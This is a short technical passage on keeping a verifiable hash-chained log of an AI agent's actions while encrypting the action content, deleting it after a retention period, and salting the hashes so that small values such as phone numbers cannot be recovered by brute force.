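A company can keep the record of an agent's actions for longer than the content of those actions. The hash chain would contain the time, the tool, the run and a hash of the arguments and result, while the arguments and result would be encrypted and stored separately. The company could delete the content after a year and still verify the chain. The log would still show that the agent sent an email at 14:07, but not what the email said. The company should add a long random number to the content before hashing it, and delete that number along with the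 content. Otherwise, someone could recover a phone number from its hash by trying every possible number.
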